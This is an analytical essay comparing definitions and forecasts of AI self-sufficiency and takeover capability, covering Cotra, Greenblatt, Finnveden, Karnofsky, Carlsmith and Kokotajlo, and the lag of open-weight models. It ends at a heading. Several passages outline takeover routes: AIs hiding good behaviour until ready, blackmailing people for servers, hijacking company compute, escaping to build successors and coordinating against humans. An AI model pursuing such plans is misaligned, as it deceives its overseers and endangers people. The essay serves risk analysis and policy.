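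Buterin gives the AI robot bodies in his thought experiment, whereas Cotra requires the robots to exist already, so his definition concerns only ability. An AI clever enough to run a power station would get credit for it even if nobody had built a robot that could turn the valves. He doesn't specify how many bodies the AI gets, though the number could decide whether it passes. Cotra's AIs also only have to survive and multiply, while Buterin's standard is "civilisation", which could include much that has no bearing on survival.

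His definition of superintelligence is close to Cotra's definition of supremacy. AI reaches superintelligence when human participation no longer adds to productivity. He thinks this became true of board games only in the past decade. In the notation above, his condition is Y(0, A) ≥ Y(H, A), which holds even if humans make no difference, whereas Cotra's supremacy requires that they reduce productivity on balance.

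### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI by the end of the year at 2.5%. She imagined AI quickly reaching about the level of top human experts in everything, then working out how to run industry with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots that factories were producing, or with other machines already in place. She thought self-sufficiency might come within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

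Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee trace most of the difference between their forecasts to robots.

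Lee has covered robotics for years and thinks machines in the physical world nearly always take longer than people expect. Six years earlier he had looked at Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's driverless cars handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long fixing the remaining errors would take. The cars now work, but spreading them to most cities will still take years.

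Lee thinks humanoid robots have further to go. They can dance, but they struggle to pick up an object without crushing it because they lack the human hand's sense of touch and fine control. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Once a prototype has all the relevant human abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

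Cotra suspects that the robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do, as she thinks happened with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots useful, and their numbers could grow quickly. She asked Lee to imagine production doubling every year. If factories built 10,000 robots in the first year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after 13 or 14, and a billion after about 17. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which ten years of doubling would provide. Lee has larger numbers in mind, which would take longer to reach, and he would start counting later because he doesn't think today's robots are good enough.

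These totals assume that the robots last. In the tenth year, factories would make about 5 million robots, or roughly 100,000 a week. If each broke down beyond repair after a week, only about 100,000 would be working at any time. Lee agreed that costs fall fairly predictably once production is growing, but he saw no similar trend for forecasting durability.

Lee and Cotra also disagreed about unwritten knowledge. Lee proposed his own removal test, in which everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, since thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that a sufficiently capable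 AI could also recover much of it by reading, experimenting and learning from its mistakes.

Lee wasn't convinced that fully automating chip factories would be profitable. Most of their routine work is probably automated already, and replacing the remaining workers might save their salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra replied that demand for AI chips was exceeding the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, so anything that made it easier to open new factories would be very profitable. This weakens the comparison with delivery robots, which earn thin margins, but not the comparison with Waymo, where the difficulty was reliability.

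In his best argument, Lee expects companies to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it, because that will be cheaper than using a humanoid robot. An industry could go on like this for decades, and its output without humans would still be zero if the remaining 1% was essential.

After a plague, the AIs could use only the robots that already existed or that they could build before the power failed, even if they no longer cared about cost and would accept expensive, clumsy ones. Cotra's decision to count deployment therefore makes Lee's economic argument directly relevant. Much of that argument would not apply under Buterin's definition, which supplies the AIs with robot bodies.

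In one reply, Cotra suggested that instead of relying on factories full of robots, highly intelligent AI might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepted that sufficiently smart AI would probably find something like this but thought it might take decades. He suggested that some abilities of the human body, such as healing a cut finger, might need an entirely different technology from steel and plastic.

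Lee and Cotra agreed more about what evidence would change their minds. Both would watch the number and quality of humanoid robots, and Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and ease of repair. If specialised robots spread quickly but humanoid ones did not, Lee would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would count as evidence any kind of automation that took over more of the work of making AI.

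### How many people would the AIs need?

Cotra expects weaker milestones, between full dependence and self-sufficiency, to be more useful for policy. One is the number of people an AI population would still need. She guessed that the AI of 2026 needed tens of millions. She imagined the number falling to about a thousand unskilled workers, each with a camera and an earpiece, carrying out the AI's instructions.

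Lee agreed that AI could direct such a society a decade or more before robots could replace the people in it, but thought it would need tens of millions of people because the odd jobs that machines can't do are scattered around the world. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machinery jams, and other places need people to work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces. He also hoped that the people wouldn't tolerate this arrangement.

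The definition of self-sufficiency doesn't account for attacks on infrastructure. In the thought experiment, all the humans die at once and leave everything in working order, including cables, data centres and power plants. An AI population that depended on a single chip factory might outlive humanity after a plague but not survive one air strike on that factory in a war. The firing test similarly assumes that the dismissed researchers delete nothing when they leave.

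Removing the humans also removes any help they might give the AI. Cotra points out that if AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might be able to coerce that many or find enough defectors. An AI that would fail the plague test might therefore do much better in a world with people in it.

In her forecasts for the end of 2026, self-sufficient AI was five times as likely as unrecoverable loss of control, the milestone on her list that includes resistance. The difference gives some idea of how much resistance matters, but resistance can't account for all of it, because a self-sufficient AI population might still be taking orders from people.

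## When does an AI count as able to take over?

A self-sufficient AI population could survive without people, but it might still lose a fight with them. Ryan Greenblatt's term "takeover-capable AI" is about winning. In his original definition, an AI is takeover-capable if there would be a better than 25% chance of a takeover supposing that no other actor had access to powerful AI. In the same notation as the firing test, that is

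P(takeover | S, no other actor has powerful AI, B) > 0.25

An AI can count as able to take over even if it couldn't overpower humanity by itself. It could escape from its developer and build a more powerful AI that it controls, which then takes over. It could also help its developers seize power, or work with an adversary of the United States. The definition therefore includes people seizing power with an AI's help, as well as AI seizing power for itself.

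Greenblatt states the required probability of success, which Cotra left open in her firing test. His figure is low enough that an AI could qualify and still have good reason not to try. In an essay on when AI might seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that saying what an AI "can do" doesn't distinguish a takeover that is very likely to succeed from one that merely has a real chance. You might be able to rob your local drug store and get away with it, but the difficulty still affects whether you try. An AI with a 25% chance of success would most likely fail, and people would probably then shut it down or retrain it. An AI that was almost certain to succeed could ignore that risk.

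### The condition does most of the work

In a comment collected in *All of Lukas Finnveden's Comments + Replies*, Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worried that "too much of the action" in this definition was in the assumption about rivals and too little in the AI. His argument goes like this:

1. Take a leading AI company, or a US adversary, with the AI it has today.
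2. Suppose that no other actor will have access to powerful AI.
3. The company can keep improving its AI, and nobody else can catch up.
4. Once it has much more powerful AI, it will have a huge advantage over the rest of the world.
5. If it then wanted to take over, it might be right to give it a better than 25% chance.
6. So today's AI may already be takeover-capable.

Today's AI contributes very little to this result. A company with only a chatbot from 2022 would need a few more years, but it would have the time because it would have no competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of takeover is 30% for a company starting with the old chatbot, 32% for one starting with today's AI and 60% for one starting with a vastly superhuman system. All three AIs would count as able to take over, although only the last is dangerous in the sense the definition was supposed to capture.

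The second step relies on the assumption holding for years. If it held for only a month, a company with today's AI could do little. But a one-month limit would also exclude an AI that could escape today and spend a year building its successor, which is one of the routes Greenblatt wants to count. Forbidding the company to develop new AI would cause the same problem. The definition has to count some takeovers by later AI without treating everything the owner might build as a capability of today's AI.

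Finnveden considered whether current AI might be excluded because it is not agentic enough to "assist" its developers or "partner" with a foreign government, and they merely use it as a tool. This would exclude today's AI only until companies build capable agents. Carlsmith thinks the AI agents that existed when he wrote already had many of the relevant properties, such as making plans and acting on them, at least in weak forms. Agency is also an odd place to draw the line, since a coup would be no less successful if the AI behind it were a very good tool.

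### Who ends up with the power

Finnveden's best guess at how to fix the definition was to require that the AIs themselves have more than a 25% chance of taking over. People could help, and the AIs could trick people who believed the AIs were working for them, but the original AIs would have to hold the power in the end. This clearly excludes current systems, because if a company used today's AI to build something better and then seized power, today's AI would not hold any of that power.

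He doubted that Greenblatt meant this, because it also excludes takeovers by people. Suppose an AI could give its developers control of every major government within a week, and that they could then switch it off. That AI would fail the test because it would never hold power.

The requirement also makes the result depend on whether an AI can control its successors. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* gives rough odds for this, assuming that AI has passed parity in AI research and does not have the goals its developers intended. Larsen puts a 20% chance on its successors sharing its goals, 20% on their goals differing but the old and new AIs striking a deal, and 60% on neither shared goals nor a deal. He expects this last outcome to become less likely as AIs get smarter.

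An AI in that last group might escape, build a stronger AI and then lose control of it. The original AI would not count as takeover-capable, because it would not have gained control of the world even though people had lost it. If the definition is meant to warn people before they lose control, it should include this AI.

### If the weights were stolen now

Finnveden also suggested dropping the hypothetical world without rivals and asking directly about two events. The first question is when it would be catastrophic for an adversary to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who had the weights could run the model without its developer's permission.

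To answer this, he compares two futures. In one, the leading AI projects immediately get security good enough to protect all their future models, and nobody steals the current weights. In the other, someone steals the current weights immediately, and then the projects get equally good security. Theft is catastrophic if the second future has a significantly higher chance of AI-assisted takeover. His example of a significant difference is a factor of two:

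P(takeover | stolen now, secure afterwards) ≥ 2 × P(takeover | not stolen, secure afterwards)

Suppose the risk is 4% without the theft and 9% with it. The theft then multiplies the risk by 2.25, so it counts as catastrophic. The AI company's own future advantages no longer determine the result, because the company can keep developing AI in both futures.

Security after the theft has to be equally good in both futures, or the comparison will also reflect the difference in security. The table shows how this could distort the result, again with invented figures.

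| Current model | Security of later models | Risk if not stolen now | Risk if stolen now | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Strong in both futures | 4% | 9% | 2.25 |
| Dangerous | Ordinary in both futures | 11% | 12% | 1.1 |
| Weak | Strong in both futures | 4% | 4% | 1 |
| Weak | Strong without the theft, ordinary with it | 4% | 11% | 2.75 |

In the second row, thieves who don't get the current model soon steal the next one. Stealing the current model therefore makes little difference, and even a dangerous model appears harmless. In the last row, a weak model appears dangerous. The current model is worthless to a thief, but in the future where it is stolen, all its successors are easy to steal too, and the ratio of 2.75 comes entirely from those later models. The comparison correctly classifies both the dangerous model and the weak one only when later security is strong in both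 futures.

*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that winning the race to AGI is worth less if rivals can steal the winner's weights, because the winner's lead won't last. Better security could therefore encourage companies and countries to race harder, although the post does not claim that this is likely. In Finnveden's comparison, the extra racing would raise the risk with or without the theft. If it added three percentage points in each case, the risk would be 7% without the theft and 12% with it. The theft would still add five points, but it would no longer double the risk.

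Defining a theft as catastrophic if it at least doubles the risk of AI takeover gives strange results when the risk from other sources is very high or very low. A risk above 50% cannot double. Larsen puts the overall chance of AI takeover at around 70%, and someone who thought it was almost that high even with good security could never classify a theft as catastrophic, however much the thieves gained. At the other extreme, a theft that raised the risk from 0.01% to 0.02% would qualify. Requiring the risk to rise by a fixed number of percentage points, such as five, would avoid both results.

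### If good judgement came six months late

Finnveden's second event is an AI seeking power while nobody controls it. He again compares two futures. In one, the leading projects immediately become good enough at judging this risk that they never again deploy a model that would do them more harm than good. In the other, this happens six months later. An uncontrolled, power-seeking AI counts as catastrophic if the delay at least doubles the chance of takeover.

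If none of the models that companies might deploy during those six months could do much damage, the delay would add little risk. To use hypothetical figures, it might raise the risk from 5% to 6%. A few years later, with more capable models, the same delay might raise it from 5% to 11%, which would meet the threshold.

Both futures end with equally good judgement for the same reason that both futures in the theft comparison end with equally good security. If the quality of judgement differed, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of careless decisions about much later models.

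Finnveden's comparison gives developers good judgement about deployment but not skill at making AI safe, because he didn't want to assume away the danger that they might have no safe AI that can compete with the unsafe kind. They would then have to choose between deploying an AI that might turn on them and losing to someone who deployed one. Good judgement would help them see this choice, but they would still have to make it unless the comparison also gave them the skill to build safe and competitive AI.

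This version has the weakness of classifying a period instead of a model. If today's models are harmless but a far more dangerous one will be ready in five months, the delay could still double the risk, so the threshold would be met five months before the dangerous model existed. This matters more when AI improves faster. The definition would also have to specify whether "deploy" includes a company's internal use of a model, since an AI might do a lot of damage during internal use before any customer saw it.

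### When intervention comes too late

Greenblatt agreed that his definition was "problematic" and made the situation hard to reason about. But he had rejected comparisons like Finnveden's because he found them even worse to think about.

He had some reason to, because a forecaster who uses them has to estimate the risk in two complete futures, neither of which will happen, and small errors can change the answer. If the real risks in the theft example were 6% and 7% instead of 4% and 9%, each estimate would be only two points off, but the ratio would fall from 2.25 to less than 1.2. This doesn't answer the objection that today's AI already meets Greenblatt's own definition, though. When Finnveden raised that objection again, Greenblatt apologised for missing it and offered a new definition.

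An AI is takeover-capable once "plausible interventions on known human controlled institutions within a few months" would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. These institutions include AI companies. For example, a government might force a company to improve its security, restrict what its AI could do or shut down a data centre.

An AI can meet this definition in two main ways. In the first, the AI can take over by itself, and outsiders can't stop it by acting on human institutions. A "rogue deployment" inside OpenAI, meaning that the AI is using the company's computers without anyone monitoring it, isn't enough if outsiders could defeat it by imposing better security. In the second, a group of people can use the AI to take over almost immediately and then resist any attempt to intervene.

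This speed requirement deals with the case of today's AI. A company with no rivals might be able to build on today's AI and dominate the world in five years, but governments would have most of that time to stop it. Takeovers by people still count if they are fast enough. The next table applies three of the definitions to invented cases.

| Case | Original definition | AIs must hold the power | Intervention-based definition |
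|---|---|---|---|
| A company starts with today's AI and needs five years to build AI that could take over | Yes | No | No |
| An AI is running unmonitored at its developer and will take over unless a government acts, which would take it a few weeks | Depends on whether the government would act | Depends on whether the government would act | No |
| Developers use an AI to seize control of the world in a week, then switch it off | Yes | No | Yes |
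| An AI has hidden copies of itself in many countries, nobody can remove them, and it is likely to win | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows a drawback of the intervention-based definition. Because the definition depends on what people could plausibly do, an AI that is about to take over doesn't count as takeover-capable if a government could have stopped it, even if that government will do nothing. Greenblatt accepts something like this. He notes that once an AI is takeover-capable in his new sense, making the situation clear to the world becomes much less useful, and human institutions can no longer so easily get "a seat at the table". The definition therefore marks when warnings become much less useful, which is one reason to consider it as a trigger for policy.

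Andrew Critch and David Krueger proposed a stricter version of this idea in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They call an AI "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if every human suddenly agreed to try.

Assuming unanimity is useful because nobody has to predict whether countries such as China and the United States would cooperate, only whether they would succeed if they did. Greenblatt considers only plausible interventions, which makes his threshold easier to meet. Suppose people could defeat an AI by switching off every data centre on Earth within a month. The AI would not be prepotent, but it would probably be takeover-capable in Greenblatt's sense, because so many governments are unlikely to agree in time.

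A prepotent AI also doesn't need to take control of anything, or even be clever. Critch and Krueger compare one possible kind to a virus, which can destroy a much more intelligent animal just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. An AI that used up the Earth's resources in this way would be unstoppable, but nobody would be ruling the world, so it isn't clear that "takeover" is the right word.

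They also count the moment when an existing AI becomes prepotent as a deployment of prepotent AI. The same AI could pass Greenblatt's intervention test in one year and fail it in another, depending on how well people could respond. Larsen makes a related point about biological weapons, which he considers the most likely route for an AI that tried to take over before reaching the level of TED-AI. If people became completely robust to such weapons, the AI would need to be more capable to take over another way, which would give people more time to notice the danger and respond.

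He very roughly estimates that preventing every takeover before TED-AI would remove about a quarter of the total risk. He thinks there is a three-quarters chance that hostile AIs would instead wait, making sure that later models shared their goals or remained under their control. TED-AI and the ability to take over therefore need separate forecasts, because a takeover might not require an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, and an AI that does match them might not meet a given takeover definition.

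### Does delay count as prevention?

Finnveden replied to the new definition with an example in which China is the only country that could build powerful AI, and asked what plausible intervention would keep its chance of takeover below 25%. China could develop its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground. Stopping it from ever building powerful AI would be extremely difficult and costly.

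If nothing plausible would stop China in the long run, even its current AI would seem to meet the definition, and the original objection would apply again. To avoid this, Finnveden thought, either a delay has to count as successful prevention or "plausible" has to include some very drastic interventions.

Greenblatt chose delay, saying he had in mind the stage at which even "aggressive intervention by a bunch of parties" might not come in time. On this reading, bombing or sanctions that pushed a Chinese takeover back from 2030 to 2040 would be a success, even if they did not make it less likely in the end. China's current AI would not be takeover-capable, because acting now would still delay a takeover by AI that China has not yet built.

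He didn't specify how long the delay has to be. If intervention postponed a takeover by only a week, it would be strange to conclude that the AI was not takeover-capable. Ten years would be enough, since governments could use the time to intervene again or build up their defences. For delays in between, the answer presumably depends on what people could do with the extra time. Six months might be plenty if they needed to move some data centres to safety, but not if they needed to invent a new defence against engineered viruses.

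Finnveden's example also brings back the assumption that nobody else has powerful AI, though Greenblatt's new wording doesn't mention rivals. If other countries can build powerful AI, they could use it to defend themselves, and China's chance of taking over might never reach 25%. How much this matters depends on how far behind the rivals are.

### If every AI were on the same side

Another definition of takeover-capable AI makes the opposite assumption about rivals. In an online discussion of words for takeoff, one participant defined it as the first set of AI systems that are coordinating with each other and could take over the world if they wanted to. Under this definition, other companies can have powerful AI, but it is on the attackers' side.

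The participant wanted to know how much time, if any, would pass between "wakeup", the point at which AI is capable enough for senior government officials to realise what is coming, and this threshold. That interval is the only time when governments could take unprecedented action while it still mattered. As with Greenblatt's intervention-based definition, the threshold depends partly on politics, because a government that was good at fighting rogue AI would move it further away. The participant added that many people believe AI will never be able to take over, even if it becomes superintelligent.

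Under both assumptions about rivals, the people resisting the takeover have no powerful AI to help them. Suppose ten companies could each run 50 million AI workers. Humanity would face 50 million of them if only one company had powerful AI, but 500 million, spread throughout the economy, if all ten companies had it and their AIs coordinated. The coordinated version of the definition should therefore be easier to meet for an AI-led takeover with a given generation of models. That version doesn't cover a takeover by developers whose AI is perfectly obedient.

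Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the best-known argument of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, not subtly manipulating us. He set aside why AIs might want to do this and asked who would win if, "for some weird reason", people kept building AIs that coordinated to overthrow humanity.

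The AIs in his argument are no smarter than people. He imagined that the first AI able to do more or less any intellectual task a human can would arrive around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from Cotra's 2020 report, he calculated that after training it, the developer could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

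Those copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thought this could quickly lead to billions of AIs, with an economy of their own at least as big as the human one.

Because people could switch off the servers, the AIs would need somewhere safe to operate, which Karnofsky called an "AI headquarters". They might persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or take over a company's servers while still appearing to do their jobs. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave themselves and avoid small revolts that were bound to fail. They could use a headquarters to develop weapons, recruit more human allies and build robots.

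Karnofsky also considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could defeat the others. He accepted that this was a reasonable response to many horror stories about new weapons. But it doesn't hold if the AIs share goals that people don't and are willing to coordinate. The outcome then depends on how many AIs there are and what resources they have, compared with humans.

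All of this assumes that the AIs coordinate. As *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* points out, hundreds of millions of them would have to work together fluidly, perhaps better than people ever could. Several hundred million scattered human workers with no reliable way to tell friends from informers would be much less of a threat than an army of the same size.

Another of Karnofsky's critics asked how the AIs would come to trust each other. If they emailed one another about their plans, a person could read the messages, or pose as an AI and ask what the plans were. The critic thought that most proposed ways for AIs to build trust would also help people oversee them. If so, one can't simply assume that the AIs have worked out how to coordinate a revolt while people still haven't worked out how to control them.

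In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith argued that if a worry about AI depends on AIs coordinating, people should say so and give enough attention to whether the AIs would coordinate. He thought vastly superhuman AIs might be far better than humans at making binding agreements, but he was less sure about somewhat superhuman AIs in a world that people still controlled.

His later essay lists what one would need to explain. The AIs must be able to coordinate, and doing so must be in their interests. If their goals differ, they would have to divide the gains, so each would gain less. They must also prefer a deal with each other to a deal with some group of humans. Copies of the same model are the most likely to have the same goals, but even they might each want power for themselves.

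AIs might not need to coordinate to take over. Carlsmith imagines that one company's best AI goes rogue, people ask another company's AI to help stop it, and the second AI goes rogue too, without any agreement between them. If each AI had a 20% chance of going rogue, the chance of both doing so would be 4% if the two chances were independent, but 20% if the AIs were trained so similarly that either both went rogue or neither did. A threshold that requires coordination would miss this way of losing control.

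Carlsmith says humanity is in a "global vulnerability condition" when it keeps its power only because it succeeds in limiting what its AIs can do, or because AIs with a real chance of taking power choose not to. AI reaches this threshold well before Greenblatt's intervention-based one, because an AI that could take over if its developers took no precautions already meets Carlsmith's, even if good security would easily stop it.

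He thinks it may be possible to avoid a situation where a single superintelligent AI could take over by itself. But his optimism depends on having other powerful AIs to watch it and improve the defences against it. A developer that relied on those AIs would be vulnerable if they sided with the superintelligence or just stopped doing what people asked.

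## Why leave out rivals and resistance, and what changes when they return?

A definition that assumes nobody else has powerful AI excludes the defensive AIs that Carlsmith's optimism depends on. Forecasters who write such definitions know that rivals and defenders exist, but leave them out for practical reasons.

### Ability and circumstances

Greenblatt gives one of these reasons in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. When he discusses the risk of AI with goals its developers didn't intend, he wants to describe an AI's capability mostly apart from "exogenous factors", the outside circumstances that determine how useful the capability is. He therefore defines "3x AI" by its help with labour and leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments.

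Greenblatt expects that shortage to get worse as the AI improves, with each doubling of research labour losing more to it than the one before. His estimate for a 10x AI implies that about 39% of the gain is lost, up from a quarter for a 3x AI. If the loss stayed at a quarter, the same 10x AI would speed up overall progress 3.7 times instead of 3.2. Greenblatt admits that measuring labour avoids only some of the outside factors.

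Rivals are outside circumstances too, and they keep changing. Suppose that in March a company's AI could overwhelm every defence in the world, and that in June a competitor releases a model that finds and repairs the weaknesses the first AI would have used. The first AI is as capable as before, but a threshold that took competitors into account would be met in March but not in June. Assuming that nobody else has powerful AI prevents this, much as Greenblatt's comparison with experts who have only the AI of January 2023 keeps the human side of his test from improving. However, the threshold then can't be used to judge whether people are safer in June than in March.

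### Forecasts for people who can still decide

Governments might use a forecast to decide whether to slow AI down. The forecast is much less useful for that decision if its dates already account for a guess about what governments will do. Suppose AI would automate AI research in 2029 if nobody intervened and in 2034 if governments restricted chips, and a forecaster thinks the two scenarios are equally likely. The average date, mid-2031, matches neither scenario. An official who reads it might conclude that there is no hurry, even though the extra time exists only if governments restrict chips.

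In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would assume AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with, for example, no government stepping in to slow it down. The group thinks this is more informative than accounting for the likelihood of slowdowns of various sizes. It also admitted that it had been unclear about this before. Its documentation had implied that its authors adjusted their dates for non-technical slowdowns, but in practice they hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Two authors who gave different dates before August 2026 may therefore have been answering different questions.

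At the same time, the group began to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A conditional forecast is well suited to this because one can run the model at full speed, run it again with less compute, and take the difference as an estimate of the policy's effect.

Assuming full speed removes political resistance from a forecast but leaves open how many companies are in the race and how far apart they are. Those details hardly matter when forecasting when AI could replace a company's coders, but they could determine the result of a takeover forecast.

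### Can anyone stay ahead in a gradual takeoff?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one party could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even in a gradual, or "soft", takeoff, when competitors would seem to have plenty of time to catch up. He uses "soft" to mean roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates his argument, explains a mistake he found in it and changes his conclusion.

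Kokotajlo argues that for much of history, a 30-year technological lead plausibly wasn't enough for a country to dominate its competitors, but during and after the Industrial Revolution it plausibly was, because technology changed more in 30 years. He conjectures that the lead needed for domination shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. Domination would then require a lead of three years in a takeoff 10 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, and less than four months in one 100 times as fast. Leads of that length are reasonably common today, so a company that started the takeoff with one and kept it for a few years could become able to dominate the world.

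Keeping the lead seemed feasible to Kokotajlo. The leader could hoard its discoveries, lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, and attract talent and investment because everyone knew it was ahead. But a company that doesn't sell its innovations loses money, and spies and defecting employees carry secrets to its rivals. He thought spying and leaks had been much more powerful in the Industrial Revolution, when rivals had decades to steal secrets and a whole economy to steal them from.

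Kokotajlo's mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world makes 10 important discoveries a year and the leading company has 30 that nobody else has, so the others need three years to catch up. If everyone then innovates 10 times faster, the world makes 100 discoveries a year, and those 30 ideas give the company a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300 of them. Kokotajlo concluded that, for a company that produces only a small part of the world's progress, this is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century.

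He compares two projects to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same is true of AI projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally.

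The example with 30 ideas can be extended to show when the leader might still win. If a 30-year lead is decisive at 10 discoveries a year, the decisive lead is 300 ideas. It stays at 300 at the higher speeds, because the lead time needed shrinks as the pace rises. The table shows how long a company already 30 ideas ahead would take to extend its lead to 300 if it hoarded all its discoveries and everyone else published theirs.

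| Discoveries a year, worldwide | Leader makes 10% of them | Leader makes 30% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (10 times faster) | 27 years | 9 years |
| 1,000 (100 times faster) | 2.7 years | 11 months |

Kokotajlo's revised view is that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage. These figures support his view at the fast end of his range. At the slow end, the company would have to keep many secrets for nine years, which seems difficult.

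Kokotajlo was tentative about the new view. When a reader asked whether the advantage should depend on ideas from the start, he agreed that his model was "a bit janky" and that a better one might work that way. Another reader suggested that research might speed up much more than spying, because spying is a social activity, and that this would make hoarding easier. Kokotajlo thought this would help the leader, but he couldn't tell whether it would help enough. He still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods.

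Christiano had accepted that a major country could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company taking control of the US government, not fighting a war against it. It would use lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery", usually after its own AIs had taken control of the company. If that is how it happens, the company has to be ahead in politics, and its lead over other AI companies may matter less.

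### How far behind are the followers?

Several groups measure how long followers take to match the leaders' published models, though nobody can count the ideas the leaders keep secret. Most of these groups compare closed models, which stay on their developers' computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open-weight models are a reasonable guide to what a defender outside the leading companies could use.

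Open-weight models are three or four months behind closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

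This kind of lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the other 29 days are the time that passed before Raschka's calculation. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops.

Followers are further behind at hacking, which an AI attempting a takeover would probably need more than most skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model on cyber tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. One of Kokotajlo's readers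 had distinguished a "broad" advantage, across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming in a single important capability. An index of general ability could easily miss a tall advantage.

All these figures are for published models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, so the real gap could be longer. But the leader's nearest rival may be another closed company, which these comparisons leave out. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Lifland explained why the scenario he wrote with Kokotajlo and others has a single dominant American company. When they started writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, mostly because it had a head start in using large amounts of compute. He now thinks a close race is more likely.

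### The same lead at different speeds

A lead of a few months can be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months. The leader's advantage is therefore

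2^(lead ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the follower's AI can complete tasks that take a person eight hours, the leader's can complete tasks that take about 14 hours. In the next table, the lead stays at 4.4 months and only the doubling time changes.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Leader's tasks, if the follower manages 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 10 hours |
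| 5.5 months | 1.7 times | 14 hours |
| 2 months | 4.6 times | 37 hours, about a working week |
| 1 month | 21 times | 169 hours, about a working month |
| Half a month | 446 times | Nearly two working years |

In the top row, the follower could probably make up the difference by spending more or working harder. In the bottom row, the follower's AI can do a day's work without help, while the leader's can do nearly two years' work.

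Kokotajlo's correction determines whether the scenarios in the lower rows could happen. If progress sped up because of research that everyone could read, the lead in months would shrink in proportion to the doubling time, to 1.6 months when the doubling time was two months and 12 days when it was half a month. The leader's advantage would stay at 1.74 times. The lead would remain 4.4 months only if each company's progress came from its own discoveries. Automating AI research makes this more plausible, because AIs running on a company's own computers would make the discoveries, which the company could keep secret.

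Lifland told AXRP that two months is "a very wide range" during a fast takeoff. The lead might even grow. A chip does more for a company with better AI, so the leader might be able to buy chips from its competitors. It could also use its AI to lobby the government to entrench its position.

So far, the data suggest that open models are gaining on closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. I wouldn't be surprised if closed models pulled further ahead once AI does most of the research, but nobody has yet observed a leader pulling away like this.

 

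### If the defenders have strong AI too

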